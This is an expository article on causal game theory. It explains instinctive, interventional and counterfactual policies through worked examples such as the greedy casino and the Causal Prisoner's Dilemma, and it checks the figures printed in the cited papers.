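# Counterfactual policies and action spaces in causal game theory

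## What do games and causal models say about how an action comes about?

Causal game theory extends game theory by modelling how a player would act without deliberating, as well as the actions the player can choose deliberately. Each player has an instinct, which is the action that the player's natural mechanism would produce if nothing overrode it. Hidden circumstances may shape both the instinct and the payoffs. A player can follow the instinct, ignore it, or use a counterfactual policy, which is a rule that takes the instinct as its input, such as "do the opposite of what I was about to do". Maiti, Jain and Bareinboim developed this idea for games with several players in *Counterfactual Rationality*, a technical report that a Columbia University laboratory first issued in January 2025.

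Game theorists have had payoff matrices, game trees and models of private information for decades. Can any of these already express a counterfactual policy and, if so, what is the causal model for? Answering this takes some background from game theory and causal modelling.

### Games

A normal-form game is the simplest description of a one-shot interaction. It lists the players, the actions available to each player, and a payoff function for each player that assigns a number to every combination of actions. All players act at once. A two-player game fits in a table. The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which the police hold two suspects separately, and each either cooperates with the other by staying silent or defects by betraying the other. Maiti and colleagues use the following payoffs, with player 1's number first in each cell.

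| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | −1, −1 | −7, −0.5 |
| **Player 1 defects** | −0.5, −7 | −1.9, −1.9 |

If player 2 stays silent, player 1 gets −1 by staying silent and −0.5 by betraying. If player 2 betrays, player 1 gets −7 by staying silent and −1.9 by betraying. Betraying is better for player 1 in both cases, and the game is symmetric, so both players betray and get −1.9 each, although each would have gotten −1 if both had stayed silent.

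Players can randomize by using a mixed strategy, which is a probability distribution over their actions. Each player draws an action independently, and a strategy's expected payoff is the average over the resulting combinations of actions, weighted by their probabilities. A strategy is a best response if no other strategy would give that player a higher expected payoff against the others' strategies. In a Nash equilibrium, every player's strategy is a best response to the rest. In the table above, the only Nash equilibrium is for both players to defect with certainty. In rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose each move a third of the time.

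When players move in sequence, a game tree (or extensive-form game) records the order. Each node inside the tree belongs to a player or to chance, each branch leaving a player's node is an action, and the payoffs are at the ends of the tree. An information set groups nodes that a player cannot tell apart. Vonk, Gonzalez Soto and Kononova (2025), in *Graphical Models for Decision-Making*, give the example of a defender who threatens retaliation and privately decides whether to mean it, after which an adversary decides whether to attack. Because the adversary cannot see whether the threat is a bluff, the adversary's two nodes form one information set, and a strategy must prescribe the same behaviour at both.

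John Harsanyi introduced Bayesian games in 1967 to model players' ignorance about the game itself, such as what a rival stands to lose, rather than about earlier moves. Each player has a type, a piece of private information that may affect the payoffs, and all players share a common prior, a probability distribution over every combination of types. A player who learns their own type updates the prior by conditional probability and then acts, so a strategy in a Bayesian game maps types to actions or to mixtures of actions. In the Bayesian version of the deterrence example that Vonk and colleagues work through, the adversary is safe from retaliation with probability 3/4 and exposed to it with probability 1/4. Retaliation lowers the exposed type's payoff by 1,000 and leaves the safe type's unchanged, and only the adversary knows its type.

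In each of these formats, the action comes from the player's strategy. The definitions include no function that would produce an action if the player didn't choose one, and most purposes don't require such a function.

### Causal models

A structural causal model (SCM) does include such a function, because it has one for every variable inside the model. An SCM consists of background variables U, whose values come from outside the model; variables V inside the model; a function for each variable in V, which computes its value from other variables in V and some of the variables in U; and a probability distribution over U. The only randomness is in the draw of U, after which running the functions in order gives every variable in V a value.

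Park and Lee (2026), in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*, illustrate the consequences with a clinic example. U is the patient's age, rescaled to be uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Physicians give treatment 0 to the oldest fifth of patients (U of 0.8 or more) and treatment 1 to everyone else. A patient on treatment 0 recovers if U is below 0.4. For treatment 1, this threshold is lower by some amount between 0 and 0.4. If that amount is 0.1, a patient on treatment 1 recovers only if U is below 0.3, so treatment 0 is never worse for any patient. Yet treatment 1 looks better in the clinic's records. Of the patients who received it, 37.5 per cent (0.3/0.8) recover, while none of those on treatment 0 do, because they are all too old to recover on either treatment.

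An intervention, written do(x), replaces the function for X with the constant x and leaves the other functions and the distribution of U unchanged. If the whole population received treatment 0, 40 per cent would recover, and if everyone received treatment 1, 30 per cent would. The ranking has reversed because the intervention cuts the link between age and treatment. Age is a confounder in this model, a factor that influences both the treatment and the outcome. If the analyst has no record of it, it is an unobserved confounder. Randomised trials exist largely to deal with such factors. They assign treatment by a coin flip, which age cannot affect.

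Judea Pearl, the computer scientist behind this style of modelling, sorts causal questions into three layers, which *On Pearl’s Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) describes as seeing, doing and imagining. Layer 1 is about association, such as what we can infer about a disease from a symptom. Layer 2 is about interventions, such as whether my headache will go if I take an aspirin. Layer 3 is about counterfactuals, or what would have happened given that something else did happen, such as whether it was the aspirin that stopped my headache.

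A layer-3 question about the clinic is whether treatment 0 would have worked for a patient who received treatment 1 and did not recover. The patient's U must lie between 0.3 and 0.8, because anyone younger would have recovered and anyone older would have received the other treatment. We then switch the treatment to 0 and run the modified model with the same U. Patients with U between 0.3 and 0.4 recover, so the probability that treatment 0 would have worked is 0.1/0.5, or one in five. A randomised trial alone does not give this probability, because no patient takes both treatments.

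Lower layers do not in general determine higher ones. The clinic's records, for example, were compatible with either treatment being better. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that for almost all SCMs, in a measure-theoretic sense, complete data from one layer leave some questions about higher layers unanswered. According to *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021), observational data never determine every interventional fact without extra assumptions, but interventional facts do determine the counterfactual ones in some special models, such as those with no randomness. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) shows that even in simple models with yes-or-no variables, the extra information needed to get from a lower layer to a higher one can grow with the square of the model's size.

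The most important feature of an SCM for games is how it treats the action. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) points out that standard reinforcement learning models don't specify how the action variable is set, and leave that to the learner. In an SCM, the action has its own function, which describes what happens before the learner intervenes, such as what the physician would prescribe anyway or which way a particle would fall. In causal game theory, the instinct is the output of this function.

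### The greedy casino

*Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, 2015) describes a decision problem in which that function affects how much a gambler wins. A casino installs two slot machines, M1 and M2. Two hidden factors influence which one a gambler chooses: whether the gambler is drunk (D = 1) and whether a machine is blinking (B = 1). Each has probability 1/2, independently of the other. The gambler's instinct is X = D xor B, which equals 1 when exactly one of the two conditions holds. X = 0 means choosing M1, and X = 1 means choosing M2. Gamblers don't know that these factors influence them, but the casino does. It fits the machines with sensors and sets the chance of winning as follows.

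| | Sober, not blinking | Sober, blinking | Drunk, not blinking | Drunk, blinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Instinct** | M1 | M2 | M2 | M1 |
| **M1 pays out** | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| **M2 pays out** | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

The four columns are equally likely. Gamblers who follow their instinct win at rates of 0.10, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.20, which average 0.15. (Maiti and colleagues, who retell the story, print 0.1 for this average, but their payout table gives 0.15.) The law requires machines to pay out at least 30 per cent of the time, so the state sends inspectors, who pick gamblers from the floor and assign them machines at random. M1 then pays out at rates of 0.10, 0.50, 0.40 and 0.20, which average exactly 0.30. M2 also averages 0.30, so the casino passes the inspection.

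On the casino floor both machines pay out 15 per cent of the time to the people who choose them, and in the inspectors' trial both pay out 30 per cent of the time, so neither result gives a gambler a reason to prefer one machine. But a gambler can do much better by always playing the machine they were not about to play. Someone about to play M1 is equally likely to be sober at a machine that is not blinking or drunk at one that is. Playing M1 wins 10 per cent of the time in the first case and 20 per cent in the second, an average of 15 per cent. Switching to M2 wins 50 and 40 per cent of the time, an average of 45 per cent. The same holds for someone about to play M2, with the machines swapped. So always switching wins 45 per cent of the time, three times as often as following instinct. Seeing both hidden factors would not help a gambler do better, because in every column of the table the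 machine that instinct rejects pays out more often.

Write $X'$ for the gambler's instinct and $Y_a$ for the payoff the gambler would get by playing machine $a$. The inspectors estimate $E[Y_a]$, the average over all gamblers. The useful quantity is $E[Y_a \mid X' = x']$, the average among gamblers whose instinct was $x'$, which belongs to layer 3 whenever $a$ and $x'$ differ. The inspectors' 0.30 is the average of 0.15, for the half of gamblers whose assigned machine matched their instinct, and 0.45, for the other half.

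That blend can be taken apart. The trial gives the overall rate for M2, the floor data give the rate for people who wanted M2 and got it, and half of all gamblers want each machine, so

$$0.30 = 0.5 \times 0.15 + 0.5 \times E[Y_{M2} \mid X' = M1],$$

and the unknown term must be 0.45. Seeing and doing together thus fix a counterfactual quantity here, though neither does so alone. Trial data by themselves would look just the same in an honest casino whose machines paid 0.30 to everyone in every condition, and there the gambler's instinct would be worthless as a guide. The subtraction also depends on there being only two machines. With three, each machine's equation has two unknowns, and somebody has to measure payoffs with the instinct on record.

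The example does not depend on the tied numbers. Bareinboim and colleagues give a second payout table, without ties, for the same two machines and the same instinct. On the casino floor, people who choose M1 win 0.40 of the time, against 0.15 for those who choose M2. In a randomised trial, M2 comes out slightly ahead, 0.375 to 0.35. Neither comparison reveals the best policy, which is again to go against instinct. People drawn to M1 win 0.60 of the time on M2, and people drawn to M2 win 0.30 of the time on M1, for an average of 0.45. Following instinct yields an average of 0.275.

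They also ran 1,000 simulations of 1,000 plays each with Thompson sampling, a standard learning algorithm that picks each option with a probability equal to its estimated chance of being the best. They scored each version by its regret, the expected winnings it lost by not always playing the best machine for the actual D and B. In the original casino, the standard algorithm, which ignores instinct, lost about 150. Random play would lose the same amount, 0.15 per play, and as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) observes, the loss keeps growing in proportion to the number of plays. A version that treated the instinct as one more observed variable lost about 11. Their causal algorithm, which also used the floor data from the start, lost about 1. Most of the improvement therefore came from having the instinct as an input. Causal reasoning explains why the instinct is worth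 recording and speeds up the learning, but an algorithm with no causal knowledge could also use the instinct once it was included as an input.

The casino example is invented, and nobody has found that gamblers choose machines by an exclusive-or rule. It is easier to believe that a physician might prescribe an expensive drug to wealthier patients on a gut feeling, without realising that those patients are better nourished and would recover anyway. The gut feeling then carries information about the patient that is not in the physician's notes. How often real instincts carry such information, and how much, is an empirical question.

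### Why a lone player never loses by using the instinct

With two machines, there are exactly four rules that turn an instinct into an action: always play M1, always play M2, follow the instinct, or reverse it. In the original casino, these pay 0.30, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.45 respectively. Ignoring the instinct and following it are both special cases of conditioning on it, so the best of all four rules pays at least as much as the best of the first three. Flipping a coin between machines does not change this, because its payoff is an average of the payoffs from the fixed machines and cannot exceed the larger of them.

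The argument carries over to any number of actions. Let $h$ be a rule that assigns an action to each possible instinct. Then

$$\max_h \sum_{x'} P(x')\, E[Y_{h(x')} \mid X' = x'] \;\ge\; \max\Big\{\max_a E[Y_a],\; E[Y]\Big\},$$

where $E[Y]$ is the payoff from following the instinct. The right-hand side is what the player can get by choosing only between the best fixed action and instinct. On the left, the player may choose a separate best action for each instinct. Constant rules and the rule $h(x') = x'$ are all among the options there, which is the entire proof. Bareinboim and colleagues state the comparison with fixed actions as a theorem and add a condition for equality: if no unobserved confounder links the instinct to the payoffs, the best counterfactual policy does no better than the best ordinary one.

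Confounding is necessary but not sufficient for a gain over fixed actions. The player gains only if no single action is best for every instinct that can arise. If M2 were the better machine both for people drawn to M1 and for people drawn to M2, "always play M2" would be optimal, no matter how strongly drink and lights affected everyone's choices. When instincts are good, as with an experienced player whose hunches reflect the hidden situation, the best rule may be to follow them.

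The guarantee applies to the best rule, so it helps only a player who knows or can learn the relevant payoffs. It also assumes that the player can notice the instinct before acting on it, and that noticing it changes nothing else, which can be difficult in practice. Finally, it covers only one player facing a fixed environment. The casino in the story never changes its payout table. If it noticed gamblers going against their instincts and reset the machines, it would become a second player, and having more options is not necessarily an advantage when others can respond.

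Suppose someone now writes the casino down as an ordinary game with one player. The table has two entries, M1 and M2, each worth 0.30. It leaves out both the 0.15 that gamblers actually collect and the 0.45 they could collect, because those figures depend on whether the chosen machine matches the gambler's instinct, and an ordinary game has no entry for what the gambler was about to do.

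## How does a causal model determine which actions a player has?

A structural causal model includes a variable for what the gambler was about to do, so a rule such as "play the other machine" is a well-defined option with its own payoff. *A Causal Approach to Game Theory*, by Maiti and colleagues, uses this idea to define a game. The machine-learning conference ICML listed the paper in 2026.

A causal multi-agent system consists of an SCM, a set of players, the action variables that each player controls, and the variables that record each player's outcome. No two players control the same variable. A causal normal-form game (CNFG) adds a reward function for each player, which converts outcomes into numbers, and a list of the kinds of action that each player may use. For a player who controls one variable with k possible values, or moves, the three kinds of action are as follows.

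| Kind of action | What the player does | Number of actions | k = 2 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Instinctive (L1)** | Carries out the instinct X′ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Interventional (L2)** | Makes a fixed move, do(x), whatever the instinct | k | 2 | 3 |
| **Counterfactual (L3)** | Notes the instinct X′ and makes the move h(X′) | k^k | 4 | 27 |

The last row grows quickly because a rule h assigns one of k moves to each of k possible instincts, which gives k^k rules. As in the casino, these include the instinctive action and the k interventional ones, leaving k^k − k − 1 new ones. With two moves, the only new rule is "do the opposite". In rock-paper-scissors there are 23, including "play whatever beats the move I was about to make".

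A counterfactual rule changes only what a player's choice depends on. It adds no physical moves, so a suspect in a police station can still only talk or stay silent.

A round of the game starts with a draw of the hidden factors, u. The players' natural functions turn u into instincts, the players' rules turn the instincts into moves, and the reward functions are then applied to the outcome of those moves under the same u. Write $X_i'(u)$ for player i's instinct and $Y_i(a_1, a_2, u)$ for player i's reward when the players make moves $a_1$ and $a_2$. Player i's expected payoff from a pair of rules is

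$$\text{payoff}_i(h_1, h_2) = \sum_u P(u)\; Y_i\big(h_1(X_1'(u)),\; h_2(X_2'(u)),\; u\big).$$

The instincts and the rewards both depend on u, so an instinct can carry information about rewards. If we replace both rules with constants, the instincts drop out of the formula and we get the entries of an ordinary payoff matrix. This matrix defines the game's interventional projection, the ordinary game in which every player is limited to interventional actions and we average rewards over the hidden factors.

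Players can also randomise. Maiti and colleagues define a mixed counterfactual policy as a probability distribution over rules. With three moves, this takes 26 free numbers to specify. Maiti and Bareinboim, in *Learning in Causal Markov Games*, give the player a probability distribution over moves for each instinct, which takes six. In a one-shot game, the two versions allow the same payoffs, because a player has only one instinct per round and so only the probability of each move after each instinct matters.

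Players often also see something before acting, such as a card or a rival's earlier move. In *Sequential Causal Games*, Maiti and Bareinboim (2026) let both interventional and counterfactual actions depend on such observations. If a player has two moves and can see which of two situations has arisen, they have four interventional plans and 16 counterfactual ones.

The causal model determines the moves, the instinct, and the payoff from each rule, but the modeller separately specifies which kinds of action a player may use. Two games can therefore have the same SCM and differ only in whether player 1 can consult an instinct before acting.

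### The Causal Prisoner's Dilemma

Maiti and colleagues' main example adds hidden circumstances to the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each suspect i has circumstances U_i, which are good (1) or bad (0) and represent things like the temperament of the police, the quality of the defence lawyer, or whether new witnesses turn up. They are bad with probability 0.6, independently for each suspect. Neither suspect can observe them, but they affect both suspects' payoffs as follows, with player 1's circumstances and payoffs first.

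| Player 1's move, player 2's move | Bad, bad | Bad, good | Good, bad | Good, good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate, cooperate** | −1.5, −1.5 | −1, −1 | −1, −1 | 0, 0 |
| **Cooperate, defect** | −14, 0 | −8, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, −3 |
| **Defect, cooperate** | 0, −14 | 0, 0 | 0, −8 | −3, 0 |
| **Defect, defect** | 0, 0 | 0, −8 | −8, 0 | 0, 0 |
| *Probability* | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.16 |

Suppose player 1 always defects and player 2 always cooperates. Player 1 loses something only when both have good circumstances, so player 1's expected payoff is 0.16 × (−3) = −0.48. Player 2's is 0.36 × (−14) + 0.24 × (−8) = −6.96. By the same calculation, each player's expected payoff is −1.02 when both always cooperate and −1.92 when both always defect. Rounded to one decimal place, these are the payoffs of the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, so a suspect who ignores instinct is playing the ordinary game,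 in which both players defect.

The suspects' instincts can relate to their circumstances in two ways. In scenario M1, both suspects read their circumstances correctly without knowing it, so their instinct is to cooperate when circumstances are good and to defect when they are bad. In scenario M2, both misread their circumstances and have the opposite instincts. If U is 1 when circumstances are good and 0 when they are bad, and we code cooperation as 0 and defection as 1, the instinct is X′ = 1 − U in M1 and X′ = U in M2.

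If both suspects in M2 follow their instincts, they both cooperate and get −1.5 when both have bad circumstances. When only player 1 has bad circumstances, player 1 cooperates, player 2 defects, and player 1 gets −8. Player 1 gets 0 in the other two columns. Player 1's expected payoff is therefore 0.36 × (−1.5) + 0.24 × (−8) = −2.46, and player 2's is the same by symmetry.

Now suppose player 1 always defects and player 2 does the opposite of instinct, which in M2 means defecting in bad circumstances and cooperating in good ones. Player 1 loses 8 when only player 1's circumstances are good and 3 when both players' circumstances are good, so player 1's average payoff is 0.24 × (−8) + 0.16 × (−3) = −2.40. Player 2 gets 0 in every column. Repeating this calculation for each pair of actions gives the whole matrix for M2.

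| M2 | Player 2 follows instinct | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects | Player 2 does the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 follows instinct** | −2.46, −2.46 | −1.26, −2.70 | −8.88, 0 | −7.68, −0.24 |
| **Player 1 cooperates** | −2.70, −1.26 | −1.02, −1.02 | −6.96, −0.48 | −5.28, −0.24 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 0, −8.88 | −0.48, −6.96 | −1.92, −1.92 | −2.40, 0 |
| **Player 1 does the opposite** | −0.24, −7.68 | −0.24, −5.28 | 0, −2.40 | 0, 0 |

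Maiti and colleagues print this matrix to one decimal place, with −2.4 for mutual instinct. For two cooperators who both have bad circumstances, they give a payoff of −1.5 in one place and −1.4 in another. With −1.4, the payoff for mutual instinct would be −2.42, which fits the printed figure better. Nothing below depends on which value is right.

The M1 matrix has the same 16 cells as the M2 matrix, but with the first and last rows swapped and the first and last columns swapped. This is because following instinct in M1 means cooperating exactly when one's circumstances are good, which is what doing the opposite of instinct means in M2. In M1, the payoffs are (0, 0) if both players follow instinct and (−2.46, −2.46) if both do the opposite.

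The four cells in the middle stay where they are. The two scenarios differ only in the functions that produce the instincts, and an intervention replaces exactly those functions. M1 and M2 therefore have the same interventional projection, and someone who knew only that 2×2 table could not tell whether the suspects should trust their instincts. (Maiti and colleagues prove that any ordinary game is compatible with causal games in which instinct does better or worse than equilibrium play.)

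Defecting against someone who follows instinct also has very different results in the two scenarios. In M2, the defector gets 0 and the other suspect gets −8.88. In M1, the defector gets −2.40 and the other suspect gets 0, as Maiti and Bareinboim also calculate in *Sequential Causal Games*.

Watching instinctive suspects would not reveal the 2×2 table either. In M2, two instinctive suspects both cooperate only when both have bad circumstances, and both defect only when both have good circumstances. An observer would therefore record −1.5 each for mutual cooperation and 0 each for mutual defection, so mutual defection would look like the best outcome available. In M1, the observer would record 0 for both players after every combination of moves and might conclude that the suspects' choices make no difference. Both records are accurate, but they include each combination of moves only in the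 circumstances that lead instinctive suspects to make it.

### From mutual instinct to mutual reversal

Maiti and colleagues describe a path through the M2 matrix in which the players gain access to more kinds of action over time.

1. Both players start by following instinct and get −2.46 each. Player 1 then begins to deliberate in the ordinary way and defects. Player 1's payoff rises to 0, and player 2's falls to −8.88.
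2. Player 2 also begins to deliberate. The better fixed move against a defector is to defect, so both now get −1.92. Ordinary game theory stops here.
3. Player 2 notices that instinct carries information and starts doing the opposite. Player 2 now gets 0, and player 1 gets −2.40.
4. Player 1 does the same, and both get 0.

At each step, the player who moves picks the best reply among the available actions. Maiti and colleagues also simulated the path with two Q-learning agents, each of which learned the value of its own actions from experience without modelling the other. Every 20,000 steps, one agent moved up to the next kind of action, and the payoffs changed in the same sequence. The simulation shows that simple learners can find these replies, but the experimenters decided when each agent moved up, so it isn't evidence that people or machines would make the transitions unprompted.

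Mutual reversal is an equilibrium in M2 because it gives both players 0, and no payoff in the table of circumstances is higher than 0. It is also the only equilibrium of the 4×4 game. Against each of the other player's four actions, doing the opposite gives a higher payoff than following instinct or always cooperating, so a player who reasons about payoffs will use neither of those two. Against the two actions that remain, doing the opposite gives 0, while defecting gives −1.92 or −2.40.

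Suppose that player 2 does the opposite of instinct in M2. If player 1's instinct is to cooperate, player 1's circumstances are bad, so cooperating would yield −8.8 on average and defecting would yield 0. If the instinct is to defect, the circumstances are good, so cooperating would yield 0 and defecting would yield −6. No fixed move can compete because player 1's better move depends on the instinct, as it did for the gambler in the casino.

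The payoffs in this example are unusually favourable to counterfactual policies. If both suspects cooperate exactly when their own circumstances are good, both get 0 in all four columns, the highest payoff in the table. The Prisoner's Dilemma's conflict between individual and joint interest disappears once the suspects can act on their circumstances. This example doesn't show that consulting one's instincts resolves social dilemmas in general.

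### When the extra actions are worthless

Suppose the payoffs are those of the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, with no hidden circumstances affecting them, and each suspect has an instinct to cooperate with probability 0.9, independently of everything else. Maiti and colleagues also use this case. If both suspects follow instinct, each gets −1.50 on average (Maiti and colleagues print −1.46), which is better than the −1.9 from mutual defection. The model is still useful for predicting how unreflective suspects would fare.

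But the instinct is useless for making a decision. Against a suspect who cooperates 90 per cent of the time, always defecting yields −0.64 and always cooperating yields −1.60. Doing the opposite of instinct yields −0.74, because it amounts to defecting 90 per cent of the time and cooperating the rest.

The general argument takes one line. Hold the rivals' strategies fixed, and let $Y_a$ be the payoff a player would get from move a, which may depend on hidden factors and on what the rivals do. Suppose the instinct carries no information about these payoffs, so that $E[Y_a \mid X' = x'] = E[Y_a]$ for every move and every instinct. Then for any rule h,

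$$\sum_{x'} P(x')\,E[Y_{h(x')} \mid X'=x'] \;=\; \sum_a P(h(X')=a)\,E[Y_a] \;\le\; \max_a E[Y_a].$$

The middle expression is the payoff from a mixed strategy that ignores the instinct and makes move a with probability P(h(X′) = a). A counterfactual rule is then a way of randomising, so the best fixed move does at least as well.

In a game with rivals, a player's instinct can be informative even if no hidden factor affects the payoffs. Suppose two people each show heads or tails, and player 1 wins if the coins match. Each person's instinct is heads half the time, but their instincts agree 80 per cent of the time because both saw the same advertisement. If player 2 follows instinct, player 1 wins 80 per cent of the time by also following instinct, but only 50 per cent of the time with a fixed choice. If player 2 tosses the coin instead, player 1 wins 50 per cent of the time either way. The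 value of a player's instinct can therefore depend on whether the rival acts on theirs.

The extra actions are worthless, whatever rules the rivals use, if the player's instinct is independent of the hidden payoff factors and the rivals' instincts taken together. Independence from each of them separately is not enough. Suppose a player has to guess whether a rival's move matches the toss of a hidden fair coin. The rival follows an instinct that is a second fair coin toss, and the player's instinct is to guess "yes" exactly when the two match. The player's instinct is then always right, even though it is independent of the hidden coin and of the rival's move when each is considered alone.

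In the Causal Prisoner's Dilemma, one suspect's instinct reveals nothing about the other's, because their circumstances are independent. Maiti and Bareinboim make the same assumption in *Learning in Causal Markov Games*, where players' instincts are independent given the state they all observe. In these models, a player's instinct can therefore help only by revealing something about payoffs or, in longer games, about what happens next.

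Maiti and colleagues give a simple sufficient condition for players to lose nothing by ignoring instinct, which is that the SCM is Markovian. In a Markovian SCM, each variable has its own background factor and these factors are independent of one another, so there are no unobserved confounders. Maiti and colleagues write that equilibrium strategies then always lie among the interventional ones, which is slightly too strong because other strategies may do equally well. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player whose instinct happens to pick each move a third of the time can follow it and be playing the equilibrium strategy. The condition is also sufficient only if players can see any variable in the model that influences both their instinct and the payoffs, since a variable they cannot see would have the same effect as a hidden factor.

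Counterfactual rules also add nothing when the instinct is already the best rule available, as in M1. *Sequential Causal Normal Form Games* (Thumm, 2025) reports a similar result for leader–follower games, where counterfactual reasoning brought no advantage if instincts already matched optimal play.

Suppose each suspect's instinct is right about their circumstances with some probability, independently of everything else. Mutual defection stops being an equilibrium only when that probability exceeds about 78 per cent. At 50 per cent, instinct carries no information, and the suspects are back in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma. At 75 per cent, it is informative, but mutual defection is still an equilibrium. Because bad circumstances are more common than good ones, a suspect whose instinct indicates good circumstances is right only two times in three. If the other suspect always defects, cooperating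 in that case gives an average payoff of −3.87 and defecting gives −3.20, so it is better to defect whatever instinct indicates.

There is a second equilibrium at 75 per cent, though, in which both suspects act on their readings. If the other suspect does so, cooperating on a good reading yields −2.64 and defecting yields −3.00. Each suspect gets −1.64 in this equilibrium, compared with −1.92 when both ignore their readings. In either case, neither suspect gains by switching alone.

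## Can a payoff matrix express instinctive and counterfactual policies?

The 4×4 table for the Causal Prisoner's Dilemma is a payoff matrix, so a matrix can list instinctive and counterfactual policies once their payoffs are known. The ordinary 2×2 matrix, which has one row or column for each physical move, doesn't contain enough information to calculate those payoffs. Maiti and colleagues describe causal games as strictly more expressive than normal-form games. This is true if the actions in a normal-form game have to be physical moves, but not if they can also be rules such as "do the opposite of instinct".

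### What the ordinary matrix leaves open

A CNFG in which every player is limited to interventional actions is equivalent to a normal-form game with the same actions. Maiti and colleagues prove this by converting each kind of game into the other. The normal-form game has the interventions as its actions and the expected rewards as the entries of its payoff matrix. To convert a normal-form game into a causal one, they create an action variable for each player and set the rewards equal to the matrix entries.

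An SCM needs a function for every variable, so converting a payoff matrix back to a causal game requires the modeller to specify the players' instincts, which the matrix does not determine. In their worked example, Maiti and colleagues make each suspect's instinct a fair coin toss and note that this does not affect the interventional payoffs. A coin that came up "cooperate" nine times out of ten would give the same interventional payoffs, so many causal games share each matrix.

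These games can differ in how often each instinct occurs. In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, two suspects do better by following instinct than by both defecting if their instinct is to cooperate 90 per cent of the time. If it is to cooperate only half the time, they get −2.60 each, worse than the −1.9 from mutual defection. (Maiti and colleagues, who use −2 for mutual defection here, get −2.5.) The matrix omits these frequencies, but an instinct that is unrelated to anything else is just a mixed strategy, so anyone who knows the frequencies can calculate the payoff from following it.

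Games with the same matrix can also differ in how instincts relate to hidden factors that affect payoffs. Knowing the frequencies doesn't help distinguish these games.

### Changing the payoff from instinct without changing the matrix

Maiti and colleagues state a theorem about how much the payoff matrix leaves undetermined. For any normal-form game, there are two causal games with that game as their interventional projection, one in which instinctive play yields at least the Nash equilibrium payoff and one in which it yields at most that payoff.

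The proof adds a bonus to a player's reward. The bonus depends on whether the player's move matches a hidden factor U, which also determines the player's instinct. A player who follows instinct always matches U. A player who makes a fixed move matches it only some of the time, and the bonus is supposed to average zero for fixed moves. If it does, it changes the payoff from following instinct without changing the ordinary payoff matrix.

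In the July 2025 revision of the report, the bonus doesn't always average zero. Player 1 has |A| moves, and U equals move a with probability s*(a), the probability that player 1 makes that move in equilibrium. The bonus is M(|A| − 1) if the move matches U and −M if it does not. The expected bonus from a fixed move a is therefore

$$s^*(a)\,M(|A|-1) - \big(1-s^*(a)\big)M = M\big(|A|\,s^*(a) - 1\big).$$

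The expected bonus is zero for every move only if the equilibrium gives every move the same probability. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the equilibrium is to defect with certainty, so the expected bonus is M for defecting and −M for cooperating. The proof requires a large negative M in one of the two causal games. If M is −10, player 1 gets 9 or 3 by cooperating, depending on what player 2 does, and −10.5 or −11.9 by defecting. Cooperating is better for player 1 in both cases, so the game is no longer a Prisoner's Dilemma. If M is +10, defecting is still best, but the equilibrium payoff rises to 8.1, the same as the payoff from following instinct.

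The original version from January 2025 made all instincts equally likely, so its bonus did average zero. But only one player received a bonus, and the result holds only for that player. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, if both suspects followed their instincts, the other suspect would get −2.60 in both causal games, which is below the equilibrium payoff in each game.

Maiti and Bareinboim use a better bonus in *Sequential Causal Games*. In their proof for game trees, each player i receives an additional

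$$\alpha_i\big(\mathbf{1}\{U_i = X_i\} - q_i(X_i)\big),$$

where $X_i$ is the player's move, $q_i(a)$ is the probability that the player's instinct is a, and the term $\mathbf{1}\{U_i = X_i\}$ is 1 if the move matches $U_i$ and 0 otherwise. A fixed move a matches with probability $q_i(a)$, so the expected bonus is $\alpha_i(q_i(a) - q_i(a)) = 0$, whatever the instinct's distribution. Someone who follows instinct always matches and receives $\alpha_i\big(1 - \sum_a q_i(a)^2\big)$ on average. This is not zero unless $\alpha_i$ is zero or the player always has the same instinct.

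If both suspects in the Prisoner's Dilemma have instincts that are fair coin tosses, the expected bonus from following instinct is α/2. When both follow instinct, each gets −1.60 if α is 2 and −3.60 if α is −2. The 2×2 matrix is the same in both cases, and so is its equilibrium payoff of −1.9. According to Thumm, who works outside the Columbia group, the framework's key insight is that models with identical interventional matrices can have different instinctive and counterfactual outcomes.

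Since α can be any number, the payoff from instinct can be too. Maiti and Bareinboim state in *Learning in Causal Markov Games* that the gap between this payoff and the equilibrium payoff can be arbitrarily large. But that requires arbitrarily large bonuses. If we know the range of possible rewards, the ordinary matrix bounds the payoff from instinct. In the casino, a play either wins or loses, and each machine's entry in the matrix is 0.30. A gambler following instinct can win only on plays where at least one machine would have paid out, which is at most 60 per cent of plays. The matrix is therefore consistent with any win rate from 0 to 60 per cent for instinct.

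### Matching pennies

Maiti and Bareinboim also apply the bonus to matching pennies. Two players each show heads or tails. Player 1 gets 1 if the coins match and −1 if they do not, and player 2 gets the opposite. In the only equilibrium, both show heads half the time and get 0 on average. In the causal version, each player's instinct is also heads half the time, independently of the other's. Player 1's instinct equals U, and player 1 gets a bonus of M/2 for a move that matches U and −M/2 for one that does not.

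If player 1 always shows heads, the two bonuses are equally likely and average zero. The same is true of tails, so the matrix is the same as in ordinary matching pennies for any M. If player 1 follows instinct, the bonus is always M/2. When both players follow instinct, player 1 therefore gets +1/2 if M is +1 and −1/2 if M is −1, while player 2 gets 0.

Someone who tosses a coin to choose a move also shows heads half the time. An observer who recorded only the moves could not distinguish this player from one who follows instinct, but the coin-tosser's bonus averages zero because the coin, unlike instinct, is unrelated to U.

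This construction establishes a result about players who follow their instincts, and Maiti and Bareinboim state the theorem for such players. In the July 2025 revision, Maiti and colleagues also conclude that when players can choose between following instinct and overriding it, their equilibrium payoffs are below the ordinary equilibrium payoff in one causal game and above it in the other. Matching pennies shows why this conclusion does not follow.

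| Player 1's average payoff | M = +1 | M = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Both players follow instinct** | +1/2 | −1/2 |
| **Equilibrium with fixed moves only** | 0 | 0 |
| **Equilibrium with fixed moves and instinct** | +1/2 | 0 |
| **Equilibrium with all counterfactual rules** | +1/2 | +1/2 |

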